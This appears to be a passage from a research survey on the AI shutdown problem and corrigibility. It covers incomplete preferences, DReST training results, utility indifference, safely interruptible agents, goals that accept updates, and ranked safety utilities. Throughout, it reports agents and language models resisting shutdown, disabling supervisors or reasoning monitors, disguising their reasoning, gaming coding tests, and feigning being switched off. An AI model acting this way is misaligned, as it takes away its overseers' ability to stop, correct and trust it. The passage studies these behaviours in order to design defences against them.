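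(Others have also turned to incomplete preferences. Benavoli and colleagues model shutdown as an assistance game in which the agent can block, cause or defer to a shutdown instruction, and combine incomplete preferences with utilities that have infinitely large gaps.)

"Preference" here refers to behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and lacks a preference between them if it would choose at random.

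Suppose the warehouse agent can shut down at midnight, having sorted 5 pallets or 3, or at dawn, having sorted 10 or 7. With POST, it prefers 5 to 3 by midnight and 10 to 7 by dawn, but has no preference between any midnight result and any dawn result. It can't be indifferent in all of these midnight–dawn comparisons, because if it were indifferent between 3 by midnight and 7 by dawn, it would prefer 5 by midnight to 7 by dawn.

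Now suppose the agent can block the button, but blocking it takes as long as sorting one pallet. A blocked button might still work, and the overseer might not press an unblocked one, so both shutdown times are possible whether or not the agent blocks the button.

| Option | Chance of midnight shutdown | Sorted if midnight | Sorted if dawn | Expected number sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 0.4 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
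| Block the button | 0.1 | 4 | 9 | 8.5 |

An ordinary maximiser blocks the button. For an agent with POST, blocking is worse whether shutdown comes at midnight or at dawn. Its only advantage is a better chance of lasting until dawn, which the agent doesn't prefer to being shut down at midnight, so the agent has no reason to block.

### When shutdown is a matter of chance

That last step doesn't follow from POST alone, because POST compares trajectories whose lengths are certain, while the options in the table are lotteries. A lottery with the odds of blocking and the results of leaving the button alone is clearly better than blocking, and the agent may well have no preference between that lottery and leaving the button alone. But this doesn't show that leaving the button alone is better than blocking, because a preferential gap between two options can persist when one of them gets worse.

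The agent therefore needs a further condition, Neutrality, which applies when two options have the same possible shutdown times. If one option is better given at least one of those times and at least as good given each of the others, the agent reliably chooses it. Thornley derives Neutrality from POST and other conditions that, according to the October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents*, competent agents plausibly satisfy.

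A stronger version, Neutrality+, also covers options that are better given one shutdown time and worse given another. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, state it, the agent chooses X over Y if both give some chance to the same finite set of shutdown times and

Σₗ u(X | l) > Σₗ u(Y | l)

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given a trajectory of length l. The chances of the different lengths don't appear in the formula. In the example, leaving the button alone scores 5 + 10 = 15 and blocking it scores 4 + 9 = 13. If the agent could repair the shelves, which would reduce the midnight result to 3 but raise the dawn result to 13, that would score 16, so it would repair them.

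Such an agent behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutting down at any moment. Cullen and colleagues compare it to a person who is certain they can't change their chance of dying. Designers can scale the utilities for each length, so the lengths needn't count equally.

These conditions don't stop the agent from interfering when it can fix its shutdown time with certainty. If blocking the button guaranteed shutdown at dawn and leaving it alone guaranteed shutdown at midnight, an agent with POST would choose between them at random, so it would sometimes block the button.

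### Training agents to be neutral

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, designed a reward function to train agents to have POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row without remembering its earlier choices, and gets less reward for a trajectory length the more often it has already chosen that length. For collecting a coin of value c in round i, the reward is

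λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is a constant between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of this length. Dividing by m keeps a long trajectory from earning more merely because it contains more coins.

With λ = 0.9 and two trajectory lengths, the best short trajectory earns 1 in the first round. If the agent chooses it, repeating it in the second round earns only 0.95, while switching to the best long trajectory earns 1.05. The agent can't deliberately alternate because it has no memory and can't tell which round it is in. Always choosing the same length earns about 1.949 over two rounds, while choosing each length with probability one half earns about 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that with more than one round, any policy that maximises expected reward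 chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible whichever length it chooses.

They measured this with two scores, written in capitals to distinguish them from the everyday words. NEUTRALITY is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σₗ P(l) · log₂ P(l)

With two possible trajectory lengths, NEUTRALITY is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. USEFULNESS is the average fraction of coins that the agent collects, out of those available in a trajectory of the length it chose.

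In one gridworld, a small grid that the agent moves through, the agent has two steps before shutdown. It can reach a coin worth 2, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and then reach a coin worth 4. To score perfectly on both measures, it must press the button half the time, and collect the larger coin when it does and the smaller coin when it doesn't.

The first agents learned to be both NEUTRAL and USEFUL. But Thornley and colleagues trained them to navigate only a single gridworld, using a simple tabular method that learns each situation separately. Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 others that were not rotated, reflected or shifted versions of the training grids. They used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with an ordinary reward for collecting coins.

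| Training | USEFULNESS in new gridworlds | NEUTRALITY in new gridworlds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The higher USEFULNESS surprised Cullen and colleagues. Agents with the ordinary reward did better on the training grids but worse on the new ones, so the authors suspect that acting partly at random keeps an agent from fitting its training grids too closely.

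The researchers also trained a small language model and at first reported almost perfect results. They later found that the order of the answer options partly explained these results, and reran the experiments with four larger models and shuffled options. In the October 2026 update, each model reads about a task, such as analysing a dataset, then chooses when it will shut down and how good its work will be. After DReST training, the four models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 on NEUTRALITY, compared with 0.02 to 0.06 after training with an ordinary reward. A perfectly random model would average about 0.90 on this test, because the researchers sampled eight answers per question. USEFULNESS stayed at 0.99 or higher.

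A harder test was whether this training would make the models neutral when shutdown is a matter of chance, a situation they had not seen in training. In one example, a model summarising a legal case has a 65% chance of shutting down early, with a summary that scores 3, and a 35% chance of shutting down late, with one that scores 9. It can spend time writing a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%, but its summary will then score only 1 or 7. The script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50 but lowers the score for either shutdown time, so a model that satisfied Neutrality would never write it.

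| Model | Pays to influence shutdown: ordinary reward | Pays: DReST | Small gain: ordinary reward | Small gain: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made every model pay to influence its shutdown less often, but on the main test the trained models still did so in about two thirds of answers or more. The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points. The researchers designed this test after noticing that DReST's effect was larger for small gains, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned from the start.

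More random answering probably doesn't fully explain the reduction under DReST. Two models fell below 50% on the follow-up test, which random answering alone can't explain. The trained models also still changed their chance of being shut down in at least 94% of answers when this improved the work, and they almost never gave something up to shut down *earlier*. However, these experiments tested stated choices about timing, and didn't include an overseer trying to stop a model from doing something it had started.

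### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents perform worse. In one of his gridworlds, an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect both coins. A NEUTRAL agent presses the button only half the time. If the longer route led to 100 coins, the agent would collect 50.5 on average and still have a perfect USEFULNESS score. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that not paying makes jail more likely.

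The design is meant to ignore that kind of connection, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Rewarding the total number of coins would teach agents to prefer longer trajectories, the preference the theorems give reason to avoid. They expect a smaller loss when agents can't choose their shutdown time with certainty, because a Neutrality+ agent still prepares for each time it might shut down. They haven't tested this yet. Even if they are right, an agent that needs another hour to finish something valuable won't give up anything to get it, so the overseer has to notice and give it the hour.

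Another difficulty is that Neutrality applies only if both options give some chance to the same shutdown times. Suppose the agent is certain that a command will stop it at midnight unless it interferes. Leaving the command alone then gives no chance of a dawn shutdown, while interfering gives some, so Neutrality doesn't forbid interfering. One can reply that a competent agent would never be certain, because a wire might fail, and even a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the command is enough for the condition to apply.

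But Neutrality+ then gives that one-in-a-million case as much weight as any other, unless designers scale it down. Suppose the agent has a minute left. It can save its records, which is worth 3 only if it shuts down now, or order supplies for next week, which is worth 5 only if it survives. With equal weights it orders the supplies, although it will almost certainly be shut down. That is a poor use of the minute, though it isn't resistance to shutdown. Designers could give less weight to survival, but the same weights would also govern the agent's planning on nights when nobody has asked it to stop.

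A long-standing worry is that others can exploit agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent is about to sort 5 pallets by midnight. If someone offers it 7 by dawn instead, it may accept, since it has no preference between the two. It may then accept an offer of 3 by midnight for the same reason, leaving it with 3 pallets by midnight when it could have had 5. The usual reply is that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

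The rule prevents the loss, but it can also make the agent look as if it prefers to run longer. After giving up 5 by midnight, the agent must refuse 3 by midnight, so it reliably keeps the later shutdown. An agent that also satisfies Neutrality still won't give anything up to shift the odds when both shutdown times remain possible.

POST is meant to be a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it has to keep working when other parts of training fail. According to the October 2026 update, training agents to have POST robustly might be as hard as giving them the right goals. Thornley is optimistic because POST is a simple condition and trainers can easily see which trajectory length an agent chose, so they can reward the agent accurately. Cullen and colleagues plan to test this by comparing how well POST and other conditions hold up in unfamiliar situations.

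The proposal still doesn't fully address subagents. In the online discussion of the update, a defender concedes that an agent with POST would create subagents if this seemed good enough for every possible shutdown time. The defender adds that the easiest subagents to make are copies, which would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent won't give anything up to hide its subagents in order to delay shutdown, so overseers would probably notice them. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't meet Soares and colleagues' requirement that the agent keep its subagents stoppable.

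### How much difficulty the theorems show

Thorstad also questions whether the shutdown problem is as hard as the theorems make it look. Whether an agent *should* shut down depends on the situation, so he restricts the problem to specified circumstances. For arguments that AI could cause human extinction or something comparably bad, these are the circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to such a catastrophe. Designers then need an agent that shuts down on request in those circumstances, doesn't try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that resists shutdown halfway through a set of maths problems might still meet this standard.

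Thorstad accepts the First Theorem's proof but argues that it leaves out the overseer's request to shut down. His dog prefers eating something disgusting off the ground to leaving it there, but drops it when told to. The dog's preference changes once it hears the order, and an agent's might too. He therefore adds a step to the model in which the overseer may ask the agent to shut down before the agent decides what to do about the button.

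A request can change the agent's preference by giving it information. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 normally and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, while shutting down is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, carrying on is worth about 9. If an urgent request raises that chance to 5%, carrying on is worth −40.5, and the agent prefers to shut down. A request can also matter to an agent that cares about respecting people's wishes. Such an agent violates the condition of indifference to attempted button manipulation, because tampering after a request shows less respect than complying.

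The first reply is compatible with the theorem, which takes the agent's preferences as given. Like the off-switch game, it relies on the agent seeing the catastrophe as bad and the request as evidence of one, so it has the same weaknesses when the agent's beliefs are wrong. The second reply explains why the agent would obey a request better than it explains why the agent would allow the request to be made. A dog that reliably drops food on command may still learn to eat out of earshot. Likewise, the penalty for ignoring a button press didn't stop the warehouse agent from disabling its button.

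Thorstad answers that anyone using the theorem to predict catastrophe must assume that agents will badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, even after emphatic warnings. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build an agent that *always* does what people want, but Thorstad points out that falling short of this is much less extreme than causing a catastrophe after being told to stop. He is right that the theorems don't establish this stronger assumption. But designers who want a shutdown button to protect against such agents can't assume that their agent isn't one of them.

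Another theorem, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, might seem to supply the missing assumption. They assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the situations the agent has met. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to other states, including some that it can keep returning to. If a learned reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to gives a function under which a patient enough agent does better by avoiding shutdown. Since both functions are equally likely and there may be many such states to swap with, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

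Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely, because it implies that an agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes has learned nothing about whether to steal an albino snake. Trained systems apply what they learn to new cases, though imperfectly. He agrees that training might include too few shutdown requests, but that is a different argument from Krakovna and Kramar's.

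He finds some support in a follow-up to Schlatter and colleagues' experiment with the maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models how to let the shutdown go ahead by continuing to ask for the next problem, and their resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them. At least some of the original resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

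## Many-step models: interruption and goals that accept updates

Training with more shutdown requests could help agents that see too few of them, but an agent that acts many times can learn from the requests and may learn to avoid them. It can also prepare for a request long before it comes, build other agents, and face a second correction after the first. Most of the models so far gave the agent only one or two moves, so they could represent little of this.

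The usual many-step model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state that depends only on the present state and action. Each step gives a reward, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the expected total of these discounted rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so an agent may put a lot of effort into removing even a small recurring loss.

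### Keeping a supervisor

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a case small enough to solve by hand. A "child" network receives a reward of r at each step from its own task while a "mother" network supervises it. When nobody is waiting, someone asks for water with probability p = 0.5 per step, and the child must serve the request within two steps. Serving it gives a reward of R. If the child tries to let a request lapse, the mother ends its run and it receives no further reward. The child can also switch the mother off, which takes one step, and then receive r at every step without interruption.

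The child's choice matters most when a request has one step left, because it must then serve the request or switch the mother off. Set r = 1 and γ = 0.95. We can find the R at which the child is indifferent:

1. Switching her off is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19, so at the threshold serving is worth 19 too.
2. With two steps left, the child works for one step and then serves, which is worth 1 + 0.95 × 19 = 19.05.
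3. With no request waiting, the value V satisfies V = 1 + 0.95 × (0.5V + 0.5 × 19.05), so V ≈ 19.1405.
4. Serving pays R and leaves nobody waiting, so R + 0.95V = 19, and R ≈ 0.8165.

In general, the threshold is

R/r = γ³p / (1 − γ + γp)

Below the threshold, the child switches the mother off. In Balogh's simulation with R = 3 and r = 6, a ratio of 0.5, the child frequently did so in all five runs. A more patient child needs a larger reward for serving, and with γ = 0.99 the threshold rises to about 0.96.

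The switch in this model turns off the supervisor, so we can't infer from the threshold whether the child would let anyone shut *it* down. Above the threshold, the child leaves its mother on because the reward for serving is high, and it would switch her off if its own task became more rewarding. Balogh's design includes a rule that blocks harmful actions however large r becomes, but the rule protects only the people asking for water. The figure of 0.8165 is also specific to these rewards and this rate of requests, and we can't use it to estimate how likely a real system is to disable its supervisor.

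### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can come to avoid supervision without any idea of what a supervisor is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. Not counting the walk outside, outdoor work then yields only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to go out.

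Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in how the agent acts rather than as something that happens to it. State s calls for an interruption with probability I(s), and the interruption then takes effect with probability θ. The agent therefore follows the interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a ledge, with probability θ · I(s), and its own policy otherwise.

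The agent's own policy is safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. More exactly, for any I and any interruption policy, there must be some way of raising θ towards 1 over time so that the gap in value between the agent's own policy and the best policy shrinks to zero. At each step, both values are calculated from the interrupted agent's actual history, assuming no interruptions from then on. A weaker version requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero.

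An agent that plans around interruptions can fail this test. Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states and γ = 0.5. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and the agent stays there, while action a gives 1 and moves it to the second state, where a gives 1 again. Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and always choosing b is worth 1.8. Now suppose that in the second state interruptions force the agent to choose b, which gives 0 there, at least half the time. Always trying to choose a is then worth at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75, so the agent does best by staying in the first state, where it is never interrupted. Without interruptions, that policy is worth 0.2 less than always choosing a, and this gap never closes.

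Whether a learning agent makes the same mistake depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of each action in each state. After an action that pays r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards

- Q-learning: r + γ · (the highest Q of any action in s′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (the Q of the action that the agent actually takes in s′)

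Suppose an interruption always forces b in the second state. The forced action pays 0, and what follows is worth at most 0.5 × 2 = 1. Sarsa therefore values a in the first state at no more than 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and comes to prefer b. Once Q-learning has good estimates, it values a in the first state at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, because a is still the best action in the second state even when the interruption prevents the agent from taking it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and report that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

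Q-learning can only have those good estimates if it sometimes gets to try a in the second state. The theorem therefore requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so some interruptions have to fail. In one schedule that works, an interruption fails with probability c/√n on the nth visit to a state, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button fails 10% of the time on the 100th visit and 1% of the time on the 10,000th. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows learning. Occasional failures may be acceptable for a robot that sorts boxes, but an overseer who presses the button because the robot is about to drive off a loading dock needs it to work the first time.

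The guarantee also holds only in the limit, so it doesn't bound how far interruptions may have distorted the agent's behaviour after any given number of steps. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover mistakes the agent can't undo, such as permanently destroying the button. Finally, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has given the agent the right reward function and wants to protect its learning. If a safely interruptible agent has the wrong goal, it still learns to pursue that goal as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

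### A correction term for an agent that plans ahead

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) studies an agent that knows exactly how its world works and plans perfectly. Holtman makes the agent's reward function part of the state of the world, so that people, accidents or the agent itself can change it. In Soares and colleagues' model, the utility function is outside the world, so nothing can damage it. Holtman thinks this is part of the reason their agent has no incentive to preserve its shutdown behaviour.

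The agent in this model runs a car factory. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 each. After six steps, people decide they no longer want petrol cars and press a button, after which each new petrol car is worth −2. The agent can instead build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect.

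Designers could try adjusting the rewards by hand. When each round of lobbying moves the press by 0.6 steps, the agent stops lobbying if an electric car is worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. Soares and colleagues had the same difficulty with a fixed payoff for shutdown.

Holtman's safety layer calculates the payment at the moment of the press, using a form of utility indifference. Let V_N be the value, from that moment on, of an agent that kept its normal reward function, and V_S the value of one that switches to the post-press function, each measured by its own function. The agent receives a single payment of

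f = V_N − V_S

Suppose ten steps remain and later rewards count in full.

- Without a press, the agent would build petrol cars and earn 10 × 20 = 200, so V_N = 200.
- After a press, it builds electric cars and earns 10 × 10 = 100, so V_S = 100.
- The payment is therefore 100, and a press now is worth 100 + 100 = 200, the same as no press.
- If the agent spends a step lobbying for delay, it earns 18 in that step and the equivalent of 9 × 20 = 180 afterwards, or 198 in total.

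Lobbying loses 2 and gains nothing. Holtman tested this in a simulator that finds the agent's best plan by checking every possible future of the toy world. With the payment in place, the agent never lobbied, even when one round of lobbying could move the press by five steps.

The payment also gives the agent a reason to protect its post-press goal, because V_S is what an agent with that goal intact would earn. Suppose the agent lets someone edit the goal so that it will keep building petrol cars after the press. By its present standards, it will then earn −200 after the press. The payment is still only 100, so the total is −100 instead of 200. In the simulations, the agent refused the edits to its reward function that would have changed its behaviour, and was indifferent to those that wouldn't.

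That protection doesn't obviously extend to the agent's equipment. V_S starts from the world at the moment somebody presses the button, including any forklifts that can't stop, so f alone would compensate the agent for having built them. When Holtman makes the toy world richer, he adds a second correction, to the normal reward. He proves that the agent with both corrections meets all five of Soares and colleagues' desiderata, and a sixth of his own, in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. He also notes that his later work describes an agent that provably meets all these desiderata but is still less corrigible than one would like.

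His examples of hostile universes show why the proof needs the restriction. In one, an unstoppable weasel chews through the wiring and scrambles the reward function, which no design could withstand. In another, a cat offers the agent extra petrol cars if it will delete its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and its successor then lobbies against pressing the stop button. If the agent is given a penalty of 10,000 for any change to its reward function, the cat has to offer about 5,000 cars. But an agent with such a penalty may devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, and anyone can extort cars from it by threatening to edit its goal, even if the threat is implausible.

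The correction has another limit. The agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it would lower car production slightly, and is indifferent if production would stay the same, but it presses or disables the button if production would rise by 1%. The agent's behavior in Carey's patched games likewise depended on a gain or loss of 0.01. Holtman thinks designers can usually discourage tampering by building the button so that reaching it takes substantial resources.

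### Goals that accept updates

In Holtman's model, the designers write the post-press reward function before they switch the agent on. But they may not know beforehand what they will want, and they may change their minds more than once. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes how to turn nearly any goal into one that accepts whatever new goal arrives through a designated channel. The algorithm starts with a reward function R, a discount factor γ and a small bonus δ.

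1. Each time the agent chooses an action, it also chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives during the action. Rejecting costs nothing.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total discounted reward it would get under the old goal if it took that action, rejected updates, and went on pursuing the old goal.
3. The new goal pays the agent that predicted amount for choosing the action, whether it accepts updates or rejects them.
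4. It pays δ more if the agent accepts them.
5. It has a discount factor of 0, so the agent cares only about the reward for its present choice. The reward arrives after the agent has chosen and before it acts.

The warehouse agent gets 10 for sorting the stock, faces a 0.4 chance of a button press, and loses 1 if it disables the button first. In this example, δ is 0.5.

| First action | Old goal, rejecting | Old goal, accepting | New goal, rejecting | New goal, accepting |
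|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 10 | 6 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |

If the agent couldn't reject a shutdown request, it would disable the button, as before. If it can reject requests freely, disabling the button is wasted effort, and rejecting the request is the only form of resistance it might still use. The new goal makes accepting the request slightly better than rejecting it, so the agent leaves the button alone and stops if someone presses it.

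The last step of the algorithm is a strong assumption, called myopia, that the agent doesn't care about its future rewards. This removes the usual reason to resist a change of goal. The agent can still carry out long plans because the predictions in step 2 extend into the future.

The main theorem applies to every "basic" goal, one that places no value on which goal the agent has. The transformed goal is corrigible, meaning that the agent's best actions would stay the same if its goal were certain to survive updates sent through the designated channel. Until someone sends an update, the agent also achieves the old goal as well as an agent that had kept it. This second result assumes that an action has the same effects whatever the agent's goal. People might treat a corrigible agent differently, though according to the paper they would probably be more willing to cooperate with it.

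The transformed agent also lets people override an action partway through. Another theorem shows that, when the agent has a rich enough set of actions to choose from, any goal with this property must reward the choice itself and ignore its consequences. Otherwise the agent could gain by choosing an action based on how likely it was to cause an override.

As with Holtman's layer, much depends on tampering reducing the agent's utility. If the quickest route through the warehouse cuts the button's cable and is worth 10.1, an agent with the old goal would take that route, and so does the transformed agent. The theorem still holds, because the agent isn't cutting the cable *in order to* avoid updates. The paper acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and suggests combining the transformation with incentives for cautious behaviour. Designers who want to correct the agent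 more than once must also transform each new goal before they send it, or the agent may resist the next update.

### Successors and experiments

An agent could accept every update and still build another agent that doesn't. The extended transformation lets the agent reject updates to the agents it creates as well as to itself, and predicts values on that basis. Making those agents corrigible then no longer looks like a loss under the old goal. The transformation also subtracts a penalty for creating agents that aren't corrigible or that would create such agents. The penalty is larger than the range of values under the old goal, so no advantage can outweigh it.

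The extension has a theorem like the first, but the theorem assumes that designers have a list of the actions that create such agents. The paper doesn't define that list in general. As a stopgap, it suggests counting any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. But the quick forklift software from the three-step model might be ordinary code, which this rule would miss.

One experiment tested the basic transformation on a small grid. The agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down and its own button to disable it. One tile was the designated channel for shutdown, so the agent was supposed to disable only the other. Across 64 training runs, transformed agents accepted a designated shutdown in 89% to 92% of tests, close to the maximum possible. Agents with ordinary rewards, or with a bonus for shutting down, accepted one in less than 10%. Agents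 that had no way to refuse a shutdown learned to disable the designated tile in 63% to 80% of runs.

In a second grid, an update would stop the agent from picking unripe fruit. There, a large bonus for accepting updates worked about as well as the transformation, but it also led agents to leave ripe fruit unpicked so they could get updated.

The August 2026 version adds a test on three language models. The models had to write code for tasks they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and they learned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw them planning to cheat. When their instructions mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time. When the instructions also gave them the transformed version of the goal, the rate fell to 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. They still cheated on 92% of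 tasks, as expected, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction. The models received the goal in a prompt, without any training, so the results show that they could follow a description of it. This is weaker evidence than the same behavior in a model that had learned to have the goal.

Training a model on the transformed goal would raise a difficulty also found in Q-learning. The agent has to predict what would happen if it rejected an update, even as training teaches it to accept. The paper suggests letting "accept" sometimes fail during training, so that the agent keeps seeing what rejection leads to.

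### When the setting changes slightly

An agent that accepts shutdown in every test will still be used in an environment slightly different from the one where it was tested. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask how much difference a small change can make. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters them, and measure how many steps it takes to reach them.

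A bisimulation metric compares two settings by measuring how similarly their decision processes behave. Roughly, two states are close if they give similar rewards and if taking the same action in each leads, with similar probabilities, to states that are also close. The two settings needn't have the same number of states.

Suppose every policy within ε of the best possible value in the tested setting reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then, in any sufficiently similar setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best possible value reaches a safe state in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead".

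The counterexample shows why the proviso matters. Suppose the new warehouse has a standby mode. An agent in standby does nothing and earns nothing, as if it were off, except that at each step it has a one-in-a-million chance of waking up. By the metric, standby is almost the same as off. An agent that goes into standby gets almost the same value as one that shuts down, so its policy counts as near-optimal even though it may never shut down. Making the chance of waking smaller brings the two settings closer together but doesn't solve the problem. The theorem excludes this case by assumption, but an overseer would especially want to rule out an agent that only looks switched off.

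The theorem also requires the designers to know the reward function the agent is pursuing, so it doesn't cover an agent that has learned some other goal. An agent counts as safe here if it reaches shutdown soon enough. Gunter and colleagues point out that such an agent might ignore a request for a while, or improperly influence the decision to shut it down, so it need not be obedient or ensure vigilance in Carey and Everitt's sense.

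They prove a separate result for systems such as language models, which needn't be near-optimal for any known reward. Here the state is the model's numerical representation of its input plus some side information, and each action is the next piece of text it produces. When the inputs in use differ only slightly from those in testing, the result limits how fast the probability that the model shuts down can fall as the difference grows. This limit depends on how quickly the model's behaviour settles. The result could help developers who keep the two sets of inputs alike so that a model can't tell when they are watching it.

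## Ranked objectives, and how far they can be verified

Several guarantees for many-step agents apply only if the designers know which reward function the agent is pursuing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) writes out a full reward function as a weighted sum of five utilities, with weights far enough apart that the safety utilities should always outweigh the task utility.

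| Utility | What it scores | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | 1 for waiting for the overseer's answer; −1 for acting without asking or switching itself off | 703 |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the switch stays as likely to work as before; otherwise minus the size of the change | 403 |
| U₃, truthfulness | 1 if every sentence the agent sends is true; otherwise −1 | 402 |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of side measures, from 0 down to −1 | 401 |
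| U₅, task reward | The overseer's payoff, from −B to B | 1 |

The designers choose the side measures, such as whether the power supply still works. The agent's penalty is the average amount by which its move changes the expected values of these measures.

The weights α₁ to α₅ must decrease in that order and satisfy three conditions, where c is the size of the smallest impact penalty above zero:

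α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅

α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

The weights in the table satisfy them for B = 100 and c = 0.5.

### One round

Theorem 1 concerns one round of the off-switch game with private information, which Nayebi extends by letting the agent send messages. An agent that maximises the weighted sum always waits, leaves the switch as likely to work as before, sends only true messages and has no impact on the side measures. Within those limits, it maximises the task reward.

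The proof that it waits compares the gain from waiting with the largest possible losses. Changing from acting alone to waiting raises U₁ from −1 to 1, which adds 2 × 703 = 1,406 to the total score. At worst, the change also replaces a true message with a false one (losing 804), raises the impact from nothing to the maximum (losing 401) and lowers the task reward from 100 to −100 (losing 200). These losses total 1,405, so waiting always scores at least 1 higher.

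The proof makes no assumptions about what the overseer knows or how well she judges. Extra information made some of Garber and colleagues' agents defer less, but it can't change whether this agent defers. This agent would also let the toddler in the self-driving car switch it off.

Because low impact ranks above the task, the agent can have a motive to get itself switched off. In the landfill example, a true report on the food raises the payoff from 1.75 to 2.5, so the agent would make the report if emptying shelves didn't count as impact. If it did count, the agent would do better to send whatever true message made the overseer press the switch, because no task reward makes up for impact. The workshop version of Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, published in February 2026, adds a side measure of how easily anyone could switch the agent off, which is meant to remove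 such motives.

Waiting for approval doesn't protect an overseer who approves everything, so Nayebi borrows the conditions of vigilance and caution from Carey and Everitt to guarantee the overseer an average utility of at least 0.

Nayebi's case for separate utilities starts from a theorem about agents that maximise a single reward. If such an agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the largest genuine reward, it will do so, whatever its designers wanted. But the weighted sum of the separate utilities is also a single reward. Nayebi answers that the gaps between the weights make the sum behave like a ranking. This holds for the options in the game, but tampering isn't one of them. If it were, a patient enough agent would tamper for the same reason.

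### Small chances of disobeying

Weights can fail when an action makes disobedience only slightly more likely. Suppose the warehouse agent can earn up to 100 for its task and places a weight of 101 on obeying. It will never choose an action that is certain to make it disobey, because that would lose 101 and gain at most 100. But suppose a forklift shortcut runs close to the shutdown button's cable. Taking it saves time worth 1 and has a 0.001 chance of cutting the cable, after which the agent couldn't obey. The expected loss is 0.001 × 101 = 0.101, which is less than the gain of 1, so the agent takes the shortcut.

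After a hundred such shortcuts, it has gained the full 100, and the chance that the cable is intact has fallen to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. A weight of 1,001 would rule out this shortcut, but not one with a 0.0001 chance of cutting the cable. The weight must exceed 100,000 to rule out every shortcut that gains up to 100 for a 0.001 loss of obedience.

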